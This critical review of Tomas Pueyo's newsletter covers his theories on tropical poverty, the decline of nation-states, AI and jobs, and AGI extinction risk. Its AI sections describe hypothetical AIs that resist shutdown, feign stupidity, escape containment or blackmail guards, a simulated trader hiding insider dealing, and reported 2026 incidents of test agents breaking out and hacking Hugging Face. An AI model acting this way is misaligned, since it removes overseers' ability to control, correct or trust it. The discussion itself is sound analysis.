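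Pueyo replied properly two months later, in *A Trip Around the World of Heat, Mountains, and Poverty* (December 2025). He accepted population as a rough measure of early wealth and went through the tropics region by region. He found he had missed the effect of constant rain, which washes nutrients out of the soil. This explains why so few people live in the Amazon and Congo basins, although both have enormous rivers and flat land. Java is the main exception, with 30 times the population density of neighbouring Borneo, because volcanic ash keeps fertilising its fields.

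India's farms could feed a huge population despite the heat because the country has a dry season and the Ganges brings fresh sediment. Once industry replaced farming as the main source of wealth, soil mattered less, but heat and disease still made workers less productive. A hot country could therefore be populous before 1800 and poor afterwards.

This is a substantive answer that improves the theory, but it also abandons much of the original argument. Soil and rain now explain much of what Pueyo had attributed to mountains, and he concedes that civilisations in the outer tropics didn't need high plateaus. The new account also depends on India falling behind after industrialisation began, when Britain ruled it. This makes it difficult to separate the effects of heat from those of colonial rule, which he had set aside as an explanation in the first essay.

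A reader found a simpler mistake. Pueyo had written that the Maya lived in the dry north of the Yucatán peninsula, which suited his theory. The reader pointed out that their greatest early cities, such as Tikal, stood in the lowland forests of northern Guatemala, and that the centre of their civilisation moved north only after those cities collapsed. Laser surveys have since found dense building under the trees, and a large population in a hot, low rainforest is about the worst case for his theory.

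Pueyo addressed some other counterexamples, including rich, mountainous Switzerland, in replies to readers' comments. He continued those replies in *Final Comments on the Theory of Mountains & Warm Countries* (Pueyo, 2025), an article for paying subscribers. He has to earn a living, but during the pandemic he asked readers to check his reasoning, and they can't do that when they have to pay to read part of his defence.

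### The end of the nation-state

The other half of "History Moves to the Cloud" is about what happens when geography matters less. In August 2021 Pueyo argued that new information technologies change who holds power, and his main example was the printing press. As Wladawsky-Berger summarises it, all power in medieval Europe except the Church's was local. Priests could read, shared Latin and wrote to each other across the continent, so the Church heard about heresies early and crushed them. Printing ended that monopoly, and Martin Luther's protest of 1517 spread too widely for the Church to burn every copy. Printers also sold books in the larger regional languages, and people who read the same books in the same language came to feel that they belonged together and to want a common government.

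A month later, *The End of Nation-States* extended the pattern into the future, opening with a scene from 2050 in which the United States has defaulted on its debt. Pueyo argued that modern states draw much of their power from gatekeepers such as broadcasters, banks, licensing offices and land registries, and that the internet lets people bypass them. His example was his own coronavirus essays, which he wrote at home and which reached governments without any newspaper's permission. Large technology companies keep some of the power that gatekeepers lose, and they negotiate with governments as equals.

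Pueyo expected blockchains to weaken states further. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together, so people can trust an entry without a bank or government office to vouch for it. He thought the technology would replace many official certificates and make income harder to tax. He also thought people who spend their lives online, mostly in English, would identify more with like-minded foreigners than with their neighbours.

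Meanwhile, states would run out of money. Companies and remote workers can move to where taxes are low, and countries will compete for them. Fewer workers have to support more pensioners. By Pueyo's figures, developed countries had more than five workers for each retired person in the 1980s, and Japan now has two. If a government can't raise taxes, print money or borrow more, it can't pay the pensions it promised.

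The strongest part of the case is the ageing of rich countries, which is well documented. The rest has had mixed results. Pueyo doubted that countries would agree on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, because Ireland, Estonia and Hungary had refused to sign and the European Union needed unanimity. All three signed within weeks, and the EU adopted the tax in 2022. But the United States later negotiated an exemption for its own companies, which is closer to what he expected. He also presented El Salvador's adoption of Bitcoin as a challenge to the international lenders, but in 2025, as part of a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund, the country stopped requiring businesses to accept it.

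He also allowed that a state could copy China and control everything within its borders, giving up growth and freedom. The thesis therefore fits both states that collapse and states that survive by repression. Only states that remain open, solvent and powerful would count against it, and because the scene is set in 2050, that can't be checked for a long time.

Two readers of the first essay responded very differently. Laurent Breillat, who is French, said he felt closer to Germans who shared his values than to compatriots who voted for the far right. Chloe Broch asked who would build roads to small towns, redistribute wealth and pay for research with no immediate return. Pueyo answered that he was predicting the end of nation-states, not hoping for it. That addresses the moral complaint, but Broch's questions also apply to the prediction, because people who need roads and pensions have a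 strong reason to keep the state going if nobody else will provide them.

A reader of the second essay pointed out that only states have large armies and nuclear weapons, and said he didn't expect states to disappear until Google had its own. Pueyo wrote very little about military force in the essay, which is probably the biggest gap in his argument. The Church lost much of its power to rulers who had soldiers, while technology companies still depend on states to protect their property and enforce their contracts.

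Pueyo was still arguing the thesis in May 2025, when he gave a talk on it at a technology conference in Poland. The programme published by Infoshare (2025) began with the words "Your country is dying." The title of the first essay had named blockchain, but this time he blamed the internet and "its children, mobile, AI, crypto".

### Writing in 2025 and 2026

Pueyo published about 90 pieces in 2025, or one every four days. He opened the year with a series on where to build ten new American cities, then wrote about Korea, Canada, Iran, Moscow, fashion, dating apps, silver and Argentina. He says he works on about 50 articles at a time, so some of them probably develop over months or years. Still, nobody can become an expert on that many subjects that quickly, so mistakes like the one about the Maya are to be expected. Readers sometimes help before publication, and more than a dozen read and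 argued over drafts of his 2023 series on Israel and Palestine.

In 2026 Pueyo has written more about what might come after present arrangements. In *Future History*, a section of the newsletter, he predicted in February that oil demand would soon peak and in March imagined oil-producing states falling into civil war by 2050. In April he argued in *Other*, the section for miscellaneous pieces, that the world has too few countries and cities, and suggested ways to found more. Five years earlier he had asked what would replace nation-states, and in these articles he tries to answer.

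His old job as a growth executive still influences his writing. In July 2026 he explained the spread of Islam by its "user acquisition, retention, and monetization tactics", and two days later he described religion as a software business, with animism as version 0 and polytheism as version 1. His other pieces that summer included short updates on geopolitics, energy, wealth taxes and space. In 2023 he said GeoHistory would always be at the heart of the newsletter, but it no longer appears in the home page description, which lists AI first.

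## How artificial intelligence became a main subject of the newsletter

In the newsletter's launch post in May 2021, Pueyo wrote that AI would make people's lives "unrecognizably better" but would also push many of them into poverty. At about the same time, he first mentioned the singularity, a supposed point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He published his first full-length article on AI in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. By then, he says, he had been playing with generative AI, which produces text and pictures, for a few years. He wrote much more about AI after it became a popular topic.

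In February 2023, *Results of the Survey on How to Improve Uncharted Territories* (Pueyo, 2023) reported that generative AI came first among the topics in a reader survey, and Pueyo promised to spend "substantially more time on it as a result". Most newsletters about the future would probably have got the same answer three months after ChatGPT's release. By December Pueyo was calling AI "the most important topic of all".

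### Which jobs grow and which disappear

*When Will AI Take Your Job*, the first big AI essay of that year, came out in March and started from a puzzle about accountants. Their share of the American population more than doubled in 50 years, even though spreadsheets should have put them out of work. Machines also made farmers far more productive, but most farming jobs disappeared.

He took his explanation from a paper by the economist James Bessen on American textiles, steel and car-making between 1800 and 2000. Output per worker kept rising in all three industries. Employment in textiles and steel also rose for nearly a century, then fell because customers had as much cloth and steel as they wanted.

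Pueyo gives the example of a piece of clothing that takes ten days to make. Machines cut the work to three days, and competition halves the price. If customers then buy four times as many pieces, the total work rises from ten days to 12, and the industry needs 20% more workers. If the work later falls to one day per piece but sales reach only five times the original level, the industry needs half the workers it started with. Jobs grow only while sales grow faster than output per worker, and food sales stop keeping up early. "You won't buy 30 avocados because they're 30 times cheaper," he wrote.

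Pueyo applied Bessen's theory to AI. If AI raises productivity very quickly, an industry might get through the growing stage in a few years instead of a century. He expected this to happen first to people who make content, because audiences already have more films, songs and articles than they have time for. When copies cost almost nothing, people choose the best, and the money goes to a few stars. Cristiano Ronaldo earned $93 million in 2017, while Pelé earned about $1.1 million in 1960, in today's money. Economists have studied this effect since the early 1980s.

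His evidence on music is weaker. To show that records and radio put live musicians out of work, he wrote that the number of American vaudeville theatres fell from about 1,500 to a few hundred in the 1920s. He got the figures from ChatGPT, which cited a $500 book he didn't buy. His editor found estimates of 800 to 1,200 theatres at the peak. To his credit, Pueyo explained all this in a footnote, but he left ChatGPT's figure in the main text. Cinema was also taking vaudeville's audience in those years, so the decline in theatres would be an imperfect measure of the effect of records and radio even if the figures were accurate.

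He was more hopeful about medicine. He argued that people put off seeing a doctor because it is slow and expensive, so cheaper and better diagnosis should bring in many more patients, and that nurses do physical work AI can't take over soon. He made a similar argument that jobs in law would increase, but his figures don't support it. He assumed that AI would do 80% of the work on a case, so each lawyer could take five times as many, and that fees would fall by 60%. The profession would then grow only if the number of cases more than quintupled, and he gave no reason to think a 60% discount would do that. He did add that if courts are short of judges, the extra cases can't go ahead and many lawyers will lose their jobs.

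He also did not expect new companies to make up for the job losses, because a business that one person can start with AI has little reason to hire thousands. He concluded that any "mostly intellectual and not regulated" job is at risk, and advised people in such jobs to start using AI tools or found a company.

He thought this would take years, or decades at most. In *How Fast Will AI Automation Arrive?*, an article for paying subscribers, Pueyo (2023) compared AI experts' opinions with prediction market forecasts. He reported that, according to the markets, the world as we know it would end in about 15 years.

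### The benefits and the fear of extinction

Pueyo wrote about the promise of AI before he wrote about its dangers. He described "Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems" as an article about AI's potential, and paired it with "Future Humans Are Sporadic Indulgences", on what people might become in a world with friendly AI. He listed both among the year's most underrated pieces. The essay on jobs gives more concrete examples of the benefits, such as a patient personal tutor for every child and a medical adviser that has read every paper and knows the patient's history. He relied on a famous claim that personal tutoring can take almost any student to the 98th percentile, although later studies have mostly found much smaller gains.

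In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Pueyo published "OpenAI and the Biggest Threat in the History of Humanity". It had 160,000 views by the end of the year. Chris Smith, a senior writer at the technology site BGR, recommended it as a great walkthrough of the affair.

The threat in the title is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Pueyo (2023) used a wider definition that also includes physical work done through robots and the ability to decide what to do. He argued that because people can improve AI, an AGI could improve itself. It wouldn't sleep, it could run 50 copies of itself at once, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He concluded that it would pass human intelligence in "hours, days, or weeks",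 or months if people are lucky. Writers on AI risk call this process FOOM.

Such a machine would act according to its goal, and nobody knows how to give it the right one. People don't agree on what they want, so they can't specify it for a machine. A wrong goal is dangerous even if it sounds harmless. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and because it could turn their atoms into paperclips. Almost any other goal gives an AI the same reasons to gather resources and prevent interference, and a reason to seem stupid until it is too strong for people to stop.

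Pueyo thought that locking up an AI wouldn't work for long. Researchers have shown that malware can send data through the vibrations of a computer's fan. Even a perfectly sealed AI is useless unless somebody talks to it, and it could then persuade or blackmail that person. He concluded that the first attempt has to succeed because there may not be a second.

Hardly any of this argument is Pueyo's own. The paperclip story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Pueyo sent readers who wanted more to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and whom he called the world expert. Pueyo explained the argument to newcomers, connected it to OpenAI and estimated how likely the outcome was. He also made up a scenario, which he said was probably not what happened, in which a coding program hacks the board's computers, provokes the firing and makes millions by betting against Microsoft's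 shares.

Some of Pueyo's explanations were flawed. He asked what would stop an AGI from rewriting its own goals, but the paperclip story implies that it would protect them, because an AI that dropped its goal of making paperclips would make fewer. He counted chatbots' false statements as lies, although most are errors. His other example, a simulated AI trader that hid its insider dealing, is much better. He also wrote that people playing an AGI had "consistently" talked their guards into releasing them. Yudkowsky, who ran the best-known of these experiments, lost two out of five and kept the transcripts private.

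Pueyo put the chance that AGI turns out well at 70–80% and worried about a 20–30% chance that it destroys humanity. Together these estimates add up to 100%, which excludes any outcome in between, including the mass poverty he had predicted in 2021. He wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, but thought even a 1% risk of extinction justified slowing down a bit.

### A reader's objection

The best reply came from a commenter who had earned a doctorate in AI in 1979, founded four start-ups and taught a Stanford course on the social and economic effects of AI. He admired Pueyo's work on automation enough to assign it to his students. But he thought the essay treated intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, and he thought self-improvement was more likely to level off. He wrote that building a machine that could wipe out humanity would take something like the Manhattan Project,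 and that people would see it coming.

Pueyo answered that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were already projects on that scale. Human brains improved slowly because evolution works by chance and selects for survival and reproduction, and machines have no such limits. This explains why machines might improve faster than brains did, but it doesn't show that the improvement would keep speeding up, as FOOM requires. Suppose an AI takes a year to double its ability. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, it gets through any number of doublings within two years. If every doubling takes a year, its ability grows exponentially but people have time to react. If each doubling is harder than the last, progress slows. Pueyo's main example of a runaway was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and overtook every human player within days. But Go has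 fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could check its progress millions of times, whereas much of what people call intelligence can't be checked that quickly.

Pueyo acknowledged that his step-by-step reasoning made doom very likely, and that he had lowered his estimate to 20% because earlier predictions of doom had failed, and "through hope". When another reader complained that nothing could prove the theory wrong, Pueyo said the sceptics had to show that the risk over the next ten years was below 1%, because the stakes were so high. That is a fair rule for deciding whether to take precautions, but it doesn't help to estimate whether the risk is 2% or 30%.

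### Why the board fired Altman

Pueyo guessed that OpenAI's board had fired Altman for neglecting safety. Two days after Altman returned, Pueyo (2023) wrote in *The Singularity Is Fear* that new clues suggested his guess was right. The main clue was a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery. Another was that Elon Musk had apparently liked Pueyo's Twitter thread.

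The clues were weaker than Pueyo made them sound. Reuters' sources called the letter one item on a longer list of grievances. The interim chief executive had already written that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", as *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reported. In March 2024 OpenAI said that an outside law firm had reached a similar conclusion and attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust. Pueyo wasn't entirely wrong, since Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the evidence has not supported the idea that the board panicked over an approaching AGI.

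Anyone could read the warning in that article, but only paying subscribers could read the rest, which covered how likely a bad AI was and how soon it might come. That is a pity, because Pueyo thought this was the most important subject in the world.

### Views in 2025 and 2026

Pueyo has come to expect AGI sooner. In November 2023 he cited forecasts from Metaculus that AGI was nine to 17 years away. He described Metaculus as a site where experts bet on events, but anyone can enter a forecast there, and no money is at stake. By February 2025, after OpenAI released its o3 model with an online research tool, Pueyo was telling subscribers in *AI Weeks When Decades Happen* (2025) how much closer the singularity was getting.

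Pueyo had also changed what he meant by "singularity". In 2023 he meant a burst of change too fast to predict, but now he meant the moment when AI beats people at every task, which it could reach gradually, one occupation after another. As evidence he cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which AI scores had just jumped. He presented it as a test that would show AI to be more intelligent than people, though its makers had warned that a high score wouldn't by itself mean AGI.

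AI then became the newsletter's main subject for much of November 2025, when Pueyo published five articles on it in 17 days. In the first, *When Will We Make God?*, he called the timing of AGI the key driver of the AI bubble. In others, he asked why technology companies were betting trillions on computing power, and used the growth of that power to judge how near AGI was. On 26 November he wrote that the world was "currently on path to socialism and poverty". The next day, in the premium article *If I Were King, How Would I Prepare for AI?* (Pueyo, 2025), he imagined ruling a medium-sized rich country and asked which measures would keep its society from collapsing as AI replaced jobs.

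This is a much darker view of work than the one he held in March 2023, when he expected some professions to grow and advised individual workers rather than governments. His advice to governments is hard to reconcile with his prediction that nation-states will drift into irrelevance, because a state that can't tax its companies can't support people who have lost their jobs. He openly said that he made himself king to skip the politics, but getting voters and companies to accept such measures may be the hardest part.

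Pueyo has left open the question of whether AI will cause human extinction. In *AI in 2026*, Pueyo (2026) listed the articles he planned to write next, including one on whether people can align AIs with their goals "or will they kill us all". His 2023 estimate of 20–30% still seems to be the clearest number he has given.

Pueyo had a real case to discuss in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo (2026) asked whether people should be more frightened, because an AI had done what the pessimists predicted, or less, because everyone was still alive. He called the AI "malicious", an odd word for a model that OpenAI was testing partly on how well it could hack. His 2023 argument doesn't depend on malice, only on an AI having a goal and lacking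 restraint. The case supports his claim that containment can fail, but not his stronger claim that nobody can stop an AI once it is out. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a piece for The Nation's newsletter, Futrelle (2026) reported that Anthropic then disclosed four similar break-ins by its own agents and Meta disclosed one.

In *How I Use AI*, published in November 2026, Pueyo (2026) called ChatGPT his main research partner and said he paid $200 a month for it and had about a dozen conversations with it a day. That April, he had invited readers to join him in using AI to change the media. He had been working on the idea since 2023, when he looked for engineers to help him build tools for writing articles together.

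### Hanson's doubling times

On 4 December 2026 Pueyo traced a history from the first DNA to AI. In "The Dawn of Magic" he compares AI to the spells he wanted to cast as a child. He argues that leaders and founders of religions have always been able to change the world with words, but only through other people, who are few and hard to coordinate. In his view, computers removed that limit.

He borrows a sequence from the economist Robin Hanson to show that this had to happen. In the sequence, something doubles at a steady rate for a long time until something new starts doubling much faster. The last column below divides each period's length by its doubling time.

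| What doubled | Doubling time | Length of period | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of DNA | 400 million years | nearly 4 billion years | about 10 |
| Size of brains | 35 million years | 500 million years | about 14 |
| Number of early humans | 250,000 years | 2 million years | about 8 |
| Number of farmers | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | about 10 |
| Industrial economy | 20 years | 200 years | about 10 |
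| Computing with transistors | 2 years | 70–80 years | 35–40 |

The first five periods had eight to 14 doublings each. Transistors have already had about three times as many, so either the next jump is long overdue or, as seems more likely, transistors don't belong in the series. Hanson's best-known work on the subject measures economic growth, and the world economy still takes decades to double, however fast chips improve. Pueyo's list switches from DNA to brains to people to money to transistors, and that much freedom makes it fairly easy to find something that doubled faster than the last thing.

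The sequence is also a poor guide to what comes next. The doubling time shrinks by a factor of 10 to 250 from one row to the next. The last row's doubling time is two years, so the same range would put the next one between three days and ten weeks, and it is unclear from the sequence what would be doubling.
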